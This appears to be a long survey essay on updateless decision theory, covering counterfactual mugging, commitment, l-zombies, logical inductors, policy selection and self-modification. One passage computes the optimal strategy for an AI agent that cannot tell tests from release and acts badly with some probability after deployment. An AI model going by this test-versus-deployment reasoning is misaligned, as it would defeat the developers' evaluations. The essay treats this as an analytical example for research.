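
So you should pay even if you never made a commitment. Much of the second premise's appeal comes from thinking about machines. An AI that could edit its own code and expected to meet Omega tomorrow would rewrite itself today as an agent that pays. If its decision theory implies that it should refuse, the theory also implies that it should adopt a different one.

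Philosophers were arguing about the second premise before Nesov described Omega's offer. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) discusses a case that Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne published in 2004. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the last, and offers them to Eve one by one over two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, and each piece is worth its share of that. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she loses 10. Taking any given piece makes her slightly better off, whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself to stop after a hundred pieces, she would get nearly all of the apple and avoid the penalty.

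Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne think Eve reasons correctly and merely lacks the useful ability to bind herself. Meacham uses the name "Binding Principle" for the general idea that a bad result doesn't count against a theory if it happens only to agents who can't bind themselves. He rejects the principle because an Eve who can bind herself faces a different decision problem, and a theory's good advice to her doesn't excuse its bad advice to an Eve who can't. Excusing a theory would be fair if every theory led to disaster without binding, but some don't.

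One that doesn't is Meacham's own "cohesive decision theory". A comprehensive strategy, CS, assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face. The agent finds the strategy with the highest value of

Σ_i ic(w_i : CS) · iu(w_i)

and does what it prescribes for the problem at hand. Here ic stands for the agent's initial credences and iu for its initial utilities, and ic(w_i : CS) is the credence in world w_i on the supposition that the agent acts on CS. You can read that supposition evidentially or causally, which gives two versions of the theory. The formula is very close to UDT's, although it has no notion of a computation whose output settles what several systems do. The agent can still respond to what it has learned, because its current credences are part of the problem that the strategy takes as input.

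Critics can answer the first premise by saying that some people never held the earlier view. DiGiovanni, in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, mentions an agent that is "born into" the problem and had no chance to commit. If you first hear of Omega when it asks for your money, you never judged beforehand that paying was a good deal. Some philosophers go further and hold that what you ought to believe at one time never depends directly on what you believed at another.

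Meacham's theory can answer this, because the initial credences don't have to be ones the agent ever held. He thinks it would be arbitrary to use the first credences of an agent's life, and prefers the credences the agent ought to have if it had no evidence. An agent can consult those at any time, so it doesn't need an earlier commitment, a plan or unusual willpower.

But this answer weakens the original argument. "You would have agreed to this" is persuasive when a real person with your interests would have agreed and you are now going back on it. Nobody has ever had no evidence at all, so the argument also needs the claim that the standpoint of someone with no evidence should govern your acts. Meacham considers the objection that an agent should do what seems reasonable on its current credences, and replies that this begs the question if "reasonable" just means what standard decision theory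 prescribes. He is right, but a critic can reply that relying on the initial credences begs the question too. Meacham rests his own case on how well the theory does in examples, and admits that some of its results are odd. For example, the theory implies that an alcoholic who expects to give in to temptation should go into a bar, because the best strategy is to go in and not drink.

### A coin tossed a million years ago

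In 2010 Fallenstein described a case that separates wanting to commit yourself in advance to paying from other reasons to pay. Omega asks you for $100 and says that it tossed a coin a million years ago. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have turned the sky green and rewarded people who it predicted would pay under a blue sky. Everyone has always seen a blue sky, so according to Fallenstein, everyone has always known enough to see that paying brings no benefit, and nobody has ever had a reason to become someone who pays. Fallenstein thought at the time that wanting to be someone who pays was the only good reason to pay, and concluded that you should refuse.

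The case must also stipulate that you have always known the terms of the deal as well as the colour of the sky. Otherwise, you could have had a reason yesterday to commit to paying whenever asked. Suppose you knew the sky was blue but thought Omega was equally likely to ask for money under a blue sky and reward people under a green one, or to do the reverse. The commitment would have lost you $100 in the first case and won you $10,000 in the second, for an average gain of $4,950.

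By 2014 Fallenstein had come to think you should pay even when there was never a reason to commit. This was partly because of the button case, where updating gives strange advice, and partly because of an argument about observers who are mathematically possible but never physically exist. If a human mind carries out a computation, there may be minds whose computations never run. Fallenstein calls these *l-zombies*, short for "logical zombies". If an l-zombie's computation did run, the l-zombie would think "I have experiences, so I exist", exactly as you do.

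Fallenstein first asks whether you may draw that conclusion yourself, given that an l-zombie following the same rule would get it wrong. Usually you may, because the thought is true whenever anyone actually has it, and the l-zombies' mistakes affect nothing. Problems involving predictors are an exception. If the coin had landed the other way, the people who grew up under a blue sky would have been l-zombies, but Omega would still have worked out how they would answer. If they reasoned "I exist, so the coin landed blue, so I should keep my money", the real people under the green sky would have lost $10,000 each. You can't arrange for only the people who exist to reason this way, so Fallenstein concludes that nobody should, and that you should pay.

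A critic can accept nearly all of this and still refuse to pay. Perhaps a rule for both real people and l-zombies should tell them to pay, the critic can say, but you are not choosing a rule for them. You exist, the sky is blue, and you are deciding what to do with your own $100. Fallenstein's argument explains why the colour of the sky doesn't matter if you should choose by rule, but it gives the critic little reason to choose that way.

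The argument also requires Omega to predict an l-zombie's answer without running its mind, since running the mind would make it exist. Readers disagreed about whether this was possible. One compared it to software that claims not to run other programs but only to work out what they would output, which amounts to running them. Another pointed out that if a program has turned 1 into 2, 5 into 10 and 100 into 200, you can guess what it will do with 10,000 without running it. Such a guess may well be accurate enough to predict a yes-or-no answer to Omega.

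Fallenstein doesn't claim that l-zombies exist, and thinks the universe is probably large enough to contain every physically possible human brain somewhere. Under Fallenstein's argument, you still update to form a picture of the world, but not to choose what to do. In the version with the 1-in-1,000 coin and humanity's survival at stake, Fallenstein says you should make the choice that dooms the world you see, but be deeply sad as you do it, because everything you have observed indicates that you are in that world.

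One reader of the 2010 post, whose example used a purple star instead of a green sky, asked how to build an AI that refuses. Telling the AI what colour the sky is doesn't help, because Omega's prediction is about an AI that has been told the same thing. The reader suggested making the AI indifferent to people under a green sky. Fallenstein preferred to make it assign a low probability to worlds that produce a green sky. With Nesov's stakes, a UDT agent refuses if its prior gives the green sky a probability below 1 in 101. A builder who has seen a blue sky can therefore put that evidence into the prior, but UDT alone doesn't determine whether the builder should.

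### Gaining for certain

Two LessWrong members independently thought of a version of the problem in which people who pay do better however the coin lands. Omega asks you for $100 on either heads or tails, then gives you $10,000 if it predicts you would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails |
|---|---|---|
| always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| pay only on heads | −$100 | $10,000 |
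| pay only on tails | $10,000 | −$100 |
| always refuse | $0 | $0 |

The argument is that a way of choosing is faulty if another would leave the agent better off whatever happens, and that agents who ignore excluded worlds are faulty in this sense because they always refuse in this problem. One of the problem's inventors couldn't think of an opposite case, where ignoring excluded worlds brings a certain gain. No such case can exist if payoffs depend only on what the agent does or would do. A policy that did better in every world than the one with the highest average payoff under the prior would have an even higher average, which is impossible.

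Some updateful agents do pay, however. Suppose you have heard "heads" and you take your answer as evidence about what you would have said on tails. Updating on heads doesn't remove Omega's prediction about tails, because that prediction is a fact about the world you are in. Paying is worth the $100 if it raises the probability that Omega predicted payment by more than 1 percentage point. An updateful EDT agent can therefore collect the $9,900 without giving the tails world any weight. A CDT agent refuses because it treats the prediction as settled.

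The agent hears "heads" in one case and "tails" in the other, but this difference gives it no reason to decide differently, just as the colour of the walls shouldn't affect a prisoner who is deciding whether to cooperate with a twin in another room.

Unequal costs do give it a reason. Suppose Omega asks for $100 on heads but $200 on tails. A $10,000 prize would make both payments worthwhile even if the answers were only weakly linked, so let the prize be $250. Always paying now yields $150 on heads and $50 on tails. Take an updateful EDT agent that thinks paying on one result raises the probability that it would pay on the other by 0.6. Paying then raises its expected prize by 0.6 × $250 = $150, which is more than the cost on heads but less than the cost on tails. So it plans to pay on heads and refuse on tails. But once it knows that it would refuse on tails, paying on heads is no longer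 evidence that it would pay on tails, so it refuses on heads too. It gets nothing, while a UDT agent gains either way.

Even so, the argument doesn't apply directly to the original problem, where someone who pays is $100 poorer on tails. You could decide to count excluded worlds only when doing so guarantees a gain. A participant in the discussion called this "an unprincipled fudge". The rule isn't inconsistent, but it does let a small change in a prize reverse your decision. If paying again costs $100 on both heads and tails, and the prizes are $101 on heads and $10,000 on tails, always paying gains $1 on heads and $9,900 on tails, so you pay. If the prize on heads is $99 instead, always paying loses $1 on heads, so you refuse and give up the $9,900 on tails.

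### Better by which measure?

Soares and Fallenstein claim that agents do better by choosing a policy in advance, but this advantage is an average under the agent's own prior, so it can disappear if the prior is badly wrong. For example, if Omega's coin actually lands heads once in 200 tosses, people who believe it is fair and always pay when asked lose an average of $49.50 per toss.

People can also agree on all the probabilities and still measure success differently. Suppose 1,000 payers and 1,000 refusers each play Nesov's game once, and half the tosses in each group land heads. The payers win $4,950,000 in total and the refusers win nothing. But if you count only the 500 people in each group whom Omega asks for money, the payers lose $50,000 and the refusers lose nothing.

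In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz (2018) prefers the second kind of count. He is a philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and disagreed with its theory. He thinks it is better to judge a theory by how it performs across a wide range of decision problems, however the agent came to face them. He accepts that selfish followers of functional decision theory often do better on average across a population, which might matter to an engineer designing an agent, but he doesn't think this shows which acts are rational.

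Schwarz's main example is blackmail. You can avoid ruin by paying $1 once. The blackmailer is very good at predicting people and probably wouldn't have approached you if you were the sort of person who refuses. Nobody will ever blackmail you again, so refusing won't deter anyone. He thinks it would be insane not to pay, since you are already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

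A defender of functional decision theory replied that you shouldn't assume you are real, because if you would refuse, you are probably a hypothetical person whom the blackmailer considered and decided to leave alone. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. The defender's argument resembles the one about simulated copies but is weaker, because a hypothetical person who is never simulated has no experiences you could mistake for your own.

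Schwarz also doubts that an engineer would always choose functional decision theory, because someone might punish agents for using it, however those agents act. A commenter replied that any theory's followers could be punished this way, so the possibility can't count against one theory. That seems right, and such cases also fall outside the argument about policies, which assumes that payoffs depend on the agent's behaviour, not its reasons.

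His other suggestion for the engineer is to change what the agent wants. A CDT agent with enough pride will refuse to pay a blackmailer, and one that cares about its twin's prison sentence will stay silent. Similarly, a CDT agent would pay Omega if it minded losing $100 less than breaking a deal it would have made. Such an agent can update and still act much like a UDT agent, but its designer has to give it the right preferences for each kind of problem.

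In another case from Schwarz, you are deciding whether to have children. Having them would make your life miserable, but you would rather have a miserable life than none. Your father probably faced the same choice and used functional decision theory, as you do. If the theory recommended having no children, you might well not exist, so it recommends having them. For illustration, let a childless life be worth 10, a life with children 1, and not existing 0, and suppose your father did what the theory recommends with probability 0.95. A recommendation to have children has an expected value of 0.95 × 1 = 0.95, and a recommendation not to has an expected value of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5.

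Schwarz points out that people who follow functional decision theory here have much worse lives than people who follow CDT. This is true of everyone alive to face the choice. Functional decision theory has the higher average with these numbers only because the average includes cases where you were never born, which your evidence excludes. So this case can't decide between the two measures, although it will make the second more attractive to many people.

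### The world that did not happen

DiGiovanni objects to counting excluded worlds. The two outcomes had equal weight before the coin toss, but he argues that the world where the coin landed the other way now "simply doesn't exist", so he sees no reason to keep choosing as though you didn't yet know the result.

DiGiovanni also denies that updating makes an agent easy to exploit. An EDT agent chooses the best act available to it, which can include making a commitment. Before the sure-loss bets on Beauty's coin, for instance, it can commit to taking only the first bet. If it had no chance to commit, it takes the later bet because that bet looks favourable when Beauty wakes, and DiGiovanni sees no mistake in that.

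DiGiovanni argues that if you make a commitment whenever you foresee a problem, you still believe in updating in the sense that your updated beliefs guide every decision you haven't already made. He grants that he can't refute someone who holds, as a basic principle, that decisions should be the best according to some prior. But he points out that the sure-loss argument relies on such a principle, or on the principle that your choices should be consistent over time. So the argument can't give much independent support to either.

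The claim that the other world doesn't exist does not by itself show that the agent should ignore it. The claim is false on the concern reading. Even on the belief reading, where it is true, the UDT agent can agree that the heads world isn't real and still follow the policy with the best average outcome. The objection also depends on the principle that you should compare only outcomes consistent with everything you already know.

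Many people reject that principle in a problem known as Parfit's hitchhiker. You are dying in the desert, and a driver who can predict your behaviour will take you to the city only if you will pay $1,000 on arrival. Suppose you are now in the city. If you compare only outcomes in which the driver rescued you, you should keep the money, but then a reliable driver would have predicted this and left you in the desert.

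You could pay the driver and still refuse Omega. Refusing to pay a driver who never makes mistakes contradicts the fact that you are in the city, but refusing Omega after the coin lands tails contradicts nothing, because the coin would have landed tails anyway. This suggests a middle position in which you keep an excluded world if your choice helps determine whether you get the evidence that excludes it, and drop it otherwise. This position gives the same answers here as Fallenstein's rule of dropping a world only if no policy would give you your present history there. But under it you miss the certain gain in the two-sided mugging when the two answers are independent, because the coin there doesn't depend on your choice either.

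### Caring less about excluded worlds

Dai has worried that being fully updateless may be wrong for people with selfish values. Most people care about themselves more than about others, but a brain can't contain a description of its owner at birth, so they must learn whom to favour. A designer could make an agent selfish by writing a detailed description of it into its utility function at creation, or by letting its utility function change as it makes observations. The second design seems closer to how people work, but it makes the agent's goals depend on what it has seen, whereas UDT's utility function ranges over whole worlds and stays fixed.

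Suppose someone copies you and puts the copies in rooms 1 and 2. Before either copy looks at the number on its door, both would agree that the copy in room 1 should give up $100 so that the other gets $10,000. Then you see that you are in room 1, and you start to care only about the person there, so you want to keep the $100. Both copies exist, and you haven't made a mistake about any fact, but you have changed whom you care about. A person who refuses to pay Omega may be doing the same thing by caring only about the version of themselves who hears "tails".

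One response is to multiply the value of excluded worlds by some k below 1, as in the button case. Dai tests this on a version of the mugging with a cost of $100 and a prize of only $101. Paying is then worthwhile when

0.5 × k × $101 > 0.5 × $100,

so k must be above 0.99. A UDT agent, for which k is 1, pays for the sake of an average gain of 50 cents. If you care even slightly less about the other version of yourself, you refuse. With Nesov's prize of $10,000, k only has to be above 0.01. Partial weighting therefore lets you pay when the prize is large and refuse when it barely covers the cost, which may be close to what many people feel.

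The argument from certain gain still applies to it, though. Suppose k is 0.5, you face a two-sided mugging with a cost of $100 and a prize of $150, and you treat your two answers as independent. On heads, the $150 you would win on tails counts as only $75, so you refuse to pay. You refuse on tails for the same reason, so you get nothing, although always paying would have gained you $50 however the coin landed. The same thing happens for any k below 1 when the prize is between $100 and $100/k.

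The other suggestion in the button case was that observations change only how much you care about yourself. If so, you would pay Omega if the prize went to a charity and refuse if you would spend it on yourself. But in the two-sided mugging you would still turn down a guaranteed gain whenever the money was for you, unless you treated your two answers as linked.

### Keeping a commitment you never made

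If paying Omega seems worthwhile in advance but pointless afterwards, you might conclude that paying is irrational but that you should do it anyway. Schmied proposed something like this in 2026 in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*. He suggests making one general commitment now to do whatever it would have been good to commit yourself to doing. Decision theory could then keep its usual account of which choices are rational, while a separate "commitment theory" studied when you should have your future self act irrationally.

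Philosophers have long asked whether a rational agent can be resolute, meaning that it carries out a plan even when doing so goes against its present preferences. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys several arguments that it can. Some are about when it is rational not to reconsider a plan, so they don't help someone who is born into the problem and has no plan to keep. Others apply the standard of rationality to ways of deliberating instead of single acts. On these arguments, it can be rational to follow a beneficial way of deliberating even when it leads you to choose against your preferences. They could cover a person who has made no plan, as UDT does.

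Schmied tests his proposal on a variant of a case by the philosopher William MacAskill. You must take one of two open boxes. Taking the right-hand box will cover your home in glitter, which takes hours to clean up. The left-hand box contains a bomb if Omega, a predictor that is wrong once in a trillion trillion times, predicted that you would take the right-hand box on seeing a bomb in the left. Otherwise, the left-hand box is empty. You see a bomb in the left-hand box, and taking that box will kill you.

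Suppose dying is as bad as a trillion evenings spent cleaning up. A policy of taking the left-hand box even with a bomb in it has an expected loss of 10⁻²⁴ × 10¹² evenings, or a trillionth of an evening. Taking the right-hand box loses almost exactly one evening. So under UDT you should take the box with the bomb. MacAskill considers this a decisive objection to functional decision theory, which has the same implication. Schmied thinks the act makes more sense as loyalty to your past self than as the rational choice. He doesn't claim that people could do it, since that depends on human psychology.

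The proposal also needs to specify when you would have made the commitment. One reader suggested any time before you learned that you would face the problem. In the blue-sky case, this would be after you had seen the sky but before you heard Omega's terms. Whether paying would have looked good then depends on what terms you expected, so you wouldn't always have committed to paying in cases where a prior formed without any evidence would favor it.

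Schmied doesn't think the new framing is enough. In the introduction to his series, *Decision theory and metaphysics*, he says the full theory makes no sense without metaphysical commitments, which he then defends. He offers commitment theory as an easier starting point for people who find the usual claims absurd. Dai objected that this gives up the word "rational" too soon. He thought it made no sense to accept that you should force your future self to be irrational before ruling out a simpler account in which you should always do what is rational. Schmied replied that rationality might have two parts, one about decisions and one about commitments. Dai asked whether there was any reason to divide it this way other than making the conclusions easier to accept.

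## What a limited reasoner should treat as an observation

Every calculation so far has assumed that it is clear what an agent has observed. That is true only of an ideal reasoner, which sees every consequence of its inputs at once. A limited reasoner also learns by calculating. You can spend an hour on a long sum and learn something new without receiving any new input. UDT could treat the answer as an input, like Omega's announcement of tails, and use it only to look up an action, or it could treat the answer as part of the prior and use it to weigh worlds. The policy formula doesn't determine which is right, because it takes both the prior and the list of possible histories as given.

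### A calculator and a second answer sheet

Nesov devised a problem in which the two treatments give opposite answers. (It differs from the earlier calculator case, where many copies of an agent bet on the same statement.) On a test, you must say whether Q is even, where Q is a formula for some whole number. The formula is too complicated for you to work out, and you have no reason to favour either answer. You type it into an old calculator that is right 99 per cent of the time and errs at random. It shows "even", and you write "even" on your answer sheet.

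Omega now asks you what to write on the answer sheet in the worlds where the calculator showed "odd" for the same formula on the same occasion. In all of those worlds, Omega will write your answer and ignore what the person there would have written. What should you tell it?

It is tempting to say "even". Q can't be even in one world and odd in another, and you are 99 per cent sure that it is even. If so, a calculator that shows "odd" has made a mistake. But compare the prior weights:

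| Q | Display | Prior weight | Your instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| even | "even" | 0.495 | has no effect |
| odd | "even" | 0.005 | has no effect |
| even | "odd" | 0.005 | fixes the answer |
| odd | "odd" | 0.495 | fixes the answer |

Telling Omega to write "odd" gives the right answer in worlds with a weight of 0.495, compared with 0.005 for "even". So ex ante you should tell Omega to write "odd", even though you should write "even" on your own sheet. You are confident that Q is even because of the large weight in the top row, where your instruction has no effect.

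A display is normally evidence about Q because it would probably have been different if Q had been different. Your instruction to Omega doesn't depend on Q in this way. In every world that shows "odd" (the bottom two rows), Omega acts on what you would say after seeing "even", so the instruction is the same whether Q is even or odd. The calculator in those worlds is right 99 times out of 100.

One reader calculated that the two instructions were equally good. The instruction "even" has a 99 per cent chance of improving the answer in 1 per cent of worlds, and a 1 per cent chance of spoiling it in the other 99 per cent. Both products are 0.0099. The reader updated on the display and then counted the worlds that the instruction would reach, and the two steps cancel. This would be correct if Omega visited one world at random and changed the sheets in worlds with the other display. The chance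 that Omega visits a world showing "even" would then be 0.99 if Q is even and 0.01 if Q is odd, so the visit would be evidence about Q. In Nesov's problem, Omega carries out your instruction wherever the calculator shows "odd", rather than choosing a world at random.

Replacing Q with a coin in a sealed box, and the calculator with an unreliable scanner, would not change any of the weights. But the coin could have landed either way, whereas one of the two parities of Q is mathematically impossible, and an ideal reasoner would give it a weight of zero from the start. The table therefore needs the prior of a reasoner who hasn't yet worked out the parity.

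In a sharper version from the discussion of the problem, you have worked out that Q is even by a method that fails once in a trillion times. You control the answer in worlds where you had only an old calculator that is wrong one time in ten, and it showed "odd". The ex ante weights are 0.45 for odd and 0.05 for even, so you should still say "odd". The same would apply if you had a proof that Q is even. But if an agent can set aside even a proof, it is hard to see what knowledge it should keep.

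### Mugging on a mathematical fact

Suppose Omega bases counterfactual mugging on a distant digit of π instead of a coin. It asks you for $100 if the digit is odd. If the digit is even, it gives you $10,000 provided you would have paid. You calculate the digit and find that it is odd.

If your prior gives each parity a weight of one half, paying is worth $4,950, as before. If your prior already includes the calculation, the worlds with an even digit have no weight, and paying loses $100. This choice between priors doesn't come up with a fair coin, because you couldn't have worked out the result before the toss. But you could have calculated the digit at any time, so someone has to decide whether the prior comes before or after the calculation.

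An agent that may need to hide what it knows, as Alice did in the card game, faces a similar problem. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes an agent that learns a hidden bit, 0 or 1, and then takes either 5 or 10. If the bit is 1, the agent also gets a large reward if a predictor thinks it would have taken the 5 on seeing a 0. With even odds on the bit and a reward of 100, taking the 5 on a 0 and the 10 on a 1 is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 110 = 57.5 before the agent sees the bit, while always taking the 10 is worth 10. But once the agent has seen a 0, taking the 5 looks worse than taking the 10.

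An agent with a Bayesian prior could return to that prior and choose a policy. The agent in the post instead uses a *logical inductor*, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It works like a market in which simple programs bet on statements, and the prices serve as probabilities. The prices improve as the market runs, but not by Bayesian updating, so the agent has no proper prior to return to.

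The agent could go back to an early set of prices instead, but these may be useless. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) points out that an inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, because it has had no time to make them coherent. The market might start by giving an even digit a probability of 0.001, which is below the threshold of 1 in 101 for paying, so the agent would refuse. The early prices might also give a high probability to Omega fining everyone who pays. A policy chosen using such beliefs would be best only according to those beliefs, which reflect almost no knowledge.

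### Choosing a policy after a little thought

One compromise is to think for a while before choosing the policy, but not for too long. abramdemski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, gives a procedure for this. (The name is Abram Demski's on the forum.) Suppose the agent has time to run its inductor for n steps:

1. It runs the inductor for a much smaller number of steps, f(n), such as the logarithm of n.
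2. It uses the beliefs it has at that point to compare policies. A policy here is a program that takes the inductor's beliefs after all n steps and returns an action.
3. It runs the inductor for the full n steps, gives the resulting beliefs to the chosen program, and does what the program returns.

If n is a million and f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, the agent chooses its policy after about 20 steps. Whatever it works out in those steps belongs to the prior, and anything it works out later is an observation. The agent occasionally picks a program at random to learn how different programs turn out.

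In the mugging with a digit of π, this agent learns to pay if the digit is too hard to calculate in f(n) steps. It also does well in a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent has more computing power than the predictor. An agent that simulated the predictor first would know what was in the opaque box and take both boxes. The predictor would expect this and leave the opaque box empty. If f(n) is small enough, the predictor can follow the agent's whole process for choosing a policy, so the agent chooses to take one box.

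In another of the post's examples, a creator runs an agent only if the agent would predictably plant flowers. Planting them is a nuisance to the agent, but not as bad as never existing. To choose planting, the agent has to pick its policy before it has worked out that it exists. If the designer puts facts about the agent into its starting beliefs, the agent can infer that it exists before it picks a policy, and it will then see no reason to plant flowers.

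The procedure also fails on other problems for any f that keeps growing. In Troll Bridge, an agent gets 5 for staying put and 10 for crossing a bridge, but if it crosses only because it is choosing at random, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. The agent should cross deliberately. But if it could prove that crossing leads to 0, it would cross only at random, so crossing would lead to 0. By Löb's theorem, an agent that can prove that a statement is true if it is provable can prove the statement itself. So the agent concludes that crossing leads to 0 and stays put. abramdemski had not checked this argument in detail, and Paul Christiano doubted it in the comments.

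Even when the procedure works, someone has to choose f. If f grows quickly, the agent may work out the digit before it picks a policy, and refuse to pay, but if f grows slowly, the agent picks its policy while it still takes absurd possibilities seriously. The post gives no rule for choosing between these risks. Richard Ngo suggested letting an even earlier set of beliefs decide how to use the early ones. Martín Soto replied that each extra layer gives more control to beliefs that are less informed. He thought the problem had no general solution, because you would have to know in advance which facts you wanted to ignore, and that requires either thinking about them or having a lucky prior. This seems right as a claim about all possible worlds, but it leaves open whether some choice of f works well in our world.

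The policy is also fixed once the agent has chosen it. A good program might then look for better policies, but the procedure doesn't ensure that it will.

### Using evidence when the predictor uses it

A choice of f divides thoughts by when they occur. Demski and colleagues suggest dividing them by what the predictor takes into account, and illustrate this with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely. Omega tosses the coin several times while you watch, then makes one toss that counts. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $10. If it lands tails, Omega may pay you $100, depending on what you would have done on heads. There are two ways Omega can decide whether to pay.

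In the first version, Omega considers only what you would have done after the practice tosses you actually saw. The best policy is then to estimate the coin's bias from those tosses and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. After nine heads in a row, the probability is exactly 10/11 and you are indifferent. After ten in a row, it is 11/12 and you should refuse.

In the second version, Omega gives you the $100 with a probability equal to your overall chance of paying when asked, averaged over all the practice tosses you might have seen. Now you should pay even after ten heads, because refusing would lower your chance of the prize on tails after every other sequence too. Each dollar of expected payment adds ten dollars to your expected prize, as it would with a fair coin.

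An agent should use a piece of evidence when the predictor also takes that evidence as given when reasoning about the agent. Demski and colleagues want a limited reasoner to treat the results of its calculations the same way. It would use whatever it had worked out unless its early beliefs gave it a good reason not to, which would limit the damage if those beliefs were bad. The researchers don't yet know which conditions on the early beliefs would guarantee this.

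An observation also needs a definition for cases where no information has come in from outside. The paper proposes replacing the observation with the full list of the agent's current beliefs, so that a policy assigns an action to every possible state of belief. But at any moment an inductor has prices for only finitely many statements, and a statement listing all of those prices would be far longer than any statement it has priced. The agent therefore has no probability for being in its current state of belief. Sam Eisenstat has proposed extra rules for the probabilities of these long statements, so that the inductor's changes in belief can count as Bayesian updates. An agent would still need sensible beliefs about what would happen if it took a certain action in a certain state of belief, and the paper offers only conjectures on this point.

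### The cost of comparing policies

Demski and Garrabrant point out that UDT needs an earlier self able to foresee every situation. This requirement is even harder to meet for a reasoner that treats its own thoughts as observations, because its earlier self must also foresee everything the reasoner might later think. If the earlier self had time to do that, the reasoner would have little need to think later.

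Even when the agent can list the situations, there may be too many policies to compare. If A actions are available after each of H histories, there are A to the power of H policies. Dai's ten-ball urn has 671 histories. If the agent rounds its predictions to the nearest per cent, it has 101 options after each history, which gives roughly 10¹³⁴⁵ policies. In this problem, the agent can instead search one history at a time, which takes only 67,771 trials.

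This shortcut isn't always available. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* reports a result about forgetful players, whose problems have the same form as those of copies that can't communicate. Suppose you know that either some strategy is worth at least v, or every strategy falls short of v by a fixed margin smaller than 1/8. Finding out which is true is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Fast methods do exist for some mild kinds of forgetting.

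The paper therefore settles for the CDT equilibria described earlier. One of its examples shows what this can give up. Developers test an AI agent in simulation, and the agent can't tell a test from the real thing. It faces a first test with probability 4/5 and, if it passes, a second with probability 4/5. If it acts badly in a test, it gets 0 and never reaches the real world. Once released, it gets 1 for acting well and 10 for acting badly. If it acts well with probability p each time, its expected payoff is

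(10 − 9p) · (0.2 + 0.16p + 0.64p²).

The best value of p is about 0.55, which is worth 2.43. Always acting badly is worth only 2 but is also a CDT equilibrium. An agent that expects to act badly everywhere else would gain 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 from acting well in the first test and lose 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 from acting well after release. A search that starts with p below about 0.02 and moves only uphill in small steps ends at p = 0.

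Tewolde and colleagues ran several algorithms on 61 problems, including tests like this one, a forgetful version of the game Battleship, and randomly generated trees. Gurobi, a commercial solver, is guaranteed to find the best strategy if it finishes. The other methods look for CDT equilibria. Gradient descent and AMSGrad repeatedly adjust the strategy to raise the payoff, in steps whose size the user has to tune. Regret matching needs no tuning, and favours the actions that would have gained the player the most in earlier rounds.

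| Method | Finished within the limits | Matched the best payoff any method found |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 28% | 36% |
| gradient descent | 72% | 44% |
| AMSGrad | 98% | 61% |
| regret matching (RM⁺ version) | 90% | 70% |

Gurobi never finished a simulation problem with more than about 100,000 points in its tree, or any other kind of problem with more than about 20,000. On one simulation problem with 540,000 points, Gurobi's best strategy after four hours was worth 6.41, while regret matching found one worth 8.54 in under 20 seconds. In the detailed results where Gurobi did finish, the faster methods had found equally good strategies, which is encouraging, but those problems were small. On another problem, constructed as a counterexample, gradient descent and regret matching both end up arbitrarily far below the best payoff. All of these problems also come with the complete tree written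 out, which a UDT agent in the real world would not have.

### Would the agent keep its own decision rule?

According to the argument from commitment, a decision theory is sound only if following it doesn't lead you to replace it. Demski and colleagues try to prove that UDT passes this test, though they describe their proofs as sketches. In their model, some actions rewrite the agent's policy, forcing the agent to respond in a particular way to certain observations. They ask when an updateless agent would strictly prefer such an action.

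A short proof shows that an agent that chooses a whole policy at once never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. The proof assumes that the world is fair, meaning that a policy's expected utility depends only on the behaviour it produces. For any policy that includes self-rewriting, another policy produces the same behaviour without it and is therefore just as good. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in a single calculation, so it never has to trust a later decision that it can't yet predict.

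Dai's 2009 version, which chooses one response at a time, has to trust its other decisions even when it shouldn't. Suppose you ask such an agent to press a red or a green button, wipe its memory of the press, tell it that this is the second round, and ask again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. As in the earlier problem of matching choices, it presses red now if it expects to press red later. If it could also rewrite its second response, it would press green now and change that response to green.

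A second theorem rules out such cases by assuming that whenever a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent also rates each of that policy's actions at least as highly as its own action. The agent then has no strict preference for rewriting itself. But this comes close to assuming the conclusion, and the paper calls the assumption "bold and unjustifiable".

Their third theorem gives the agent more reasoning to do. It replaces the earlier assumptions with five others:

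- Each rewriting action changes one response to some other observation, and can't set off further rewriting.
- Rewriting a response is worth exactly as much as acting the same way outwardly while already having that response.
- The agent knows that it follows the 2009 rule, though not which actions the rule will produce.
- It is certain that the response it would choose separately for one observation also belongs to the best pair of responses for two.
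- It expects a response chosen by maximizing to do at least as well as the best response it could name.

Under these conditions, too, the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, but here it doesn't need to know what it will do later. The last condition is the most demanding. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The proof also requires the agent to form expectations about its own expectations, which is hard to do consistently.

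In all three theorems, the agent uses its own prior to judge whether to rewrite its rule, so the theorems don't show that the prior is any good. An agent that chose its policy while it still believed that Omega fines everyone who pays would be equally content to keep its rule. The theorems also leave out the limits on calculation that made it hard to say what counts as an observation. The authors conjecture that a version of the 2009 rule can be made to work for a reasoner with those limits, but haven't proved it.
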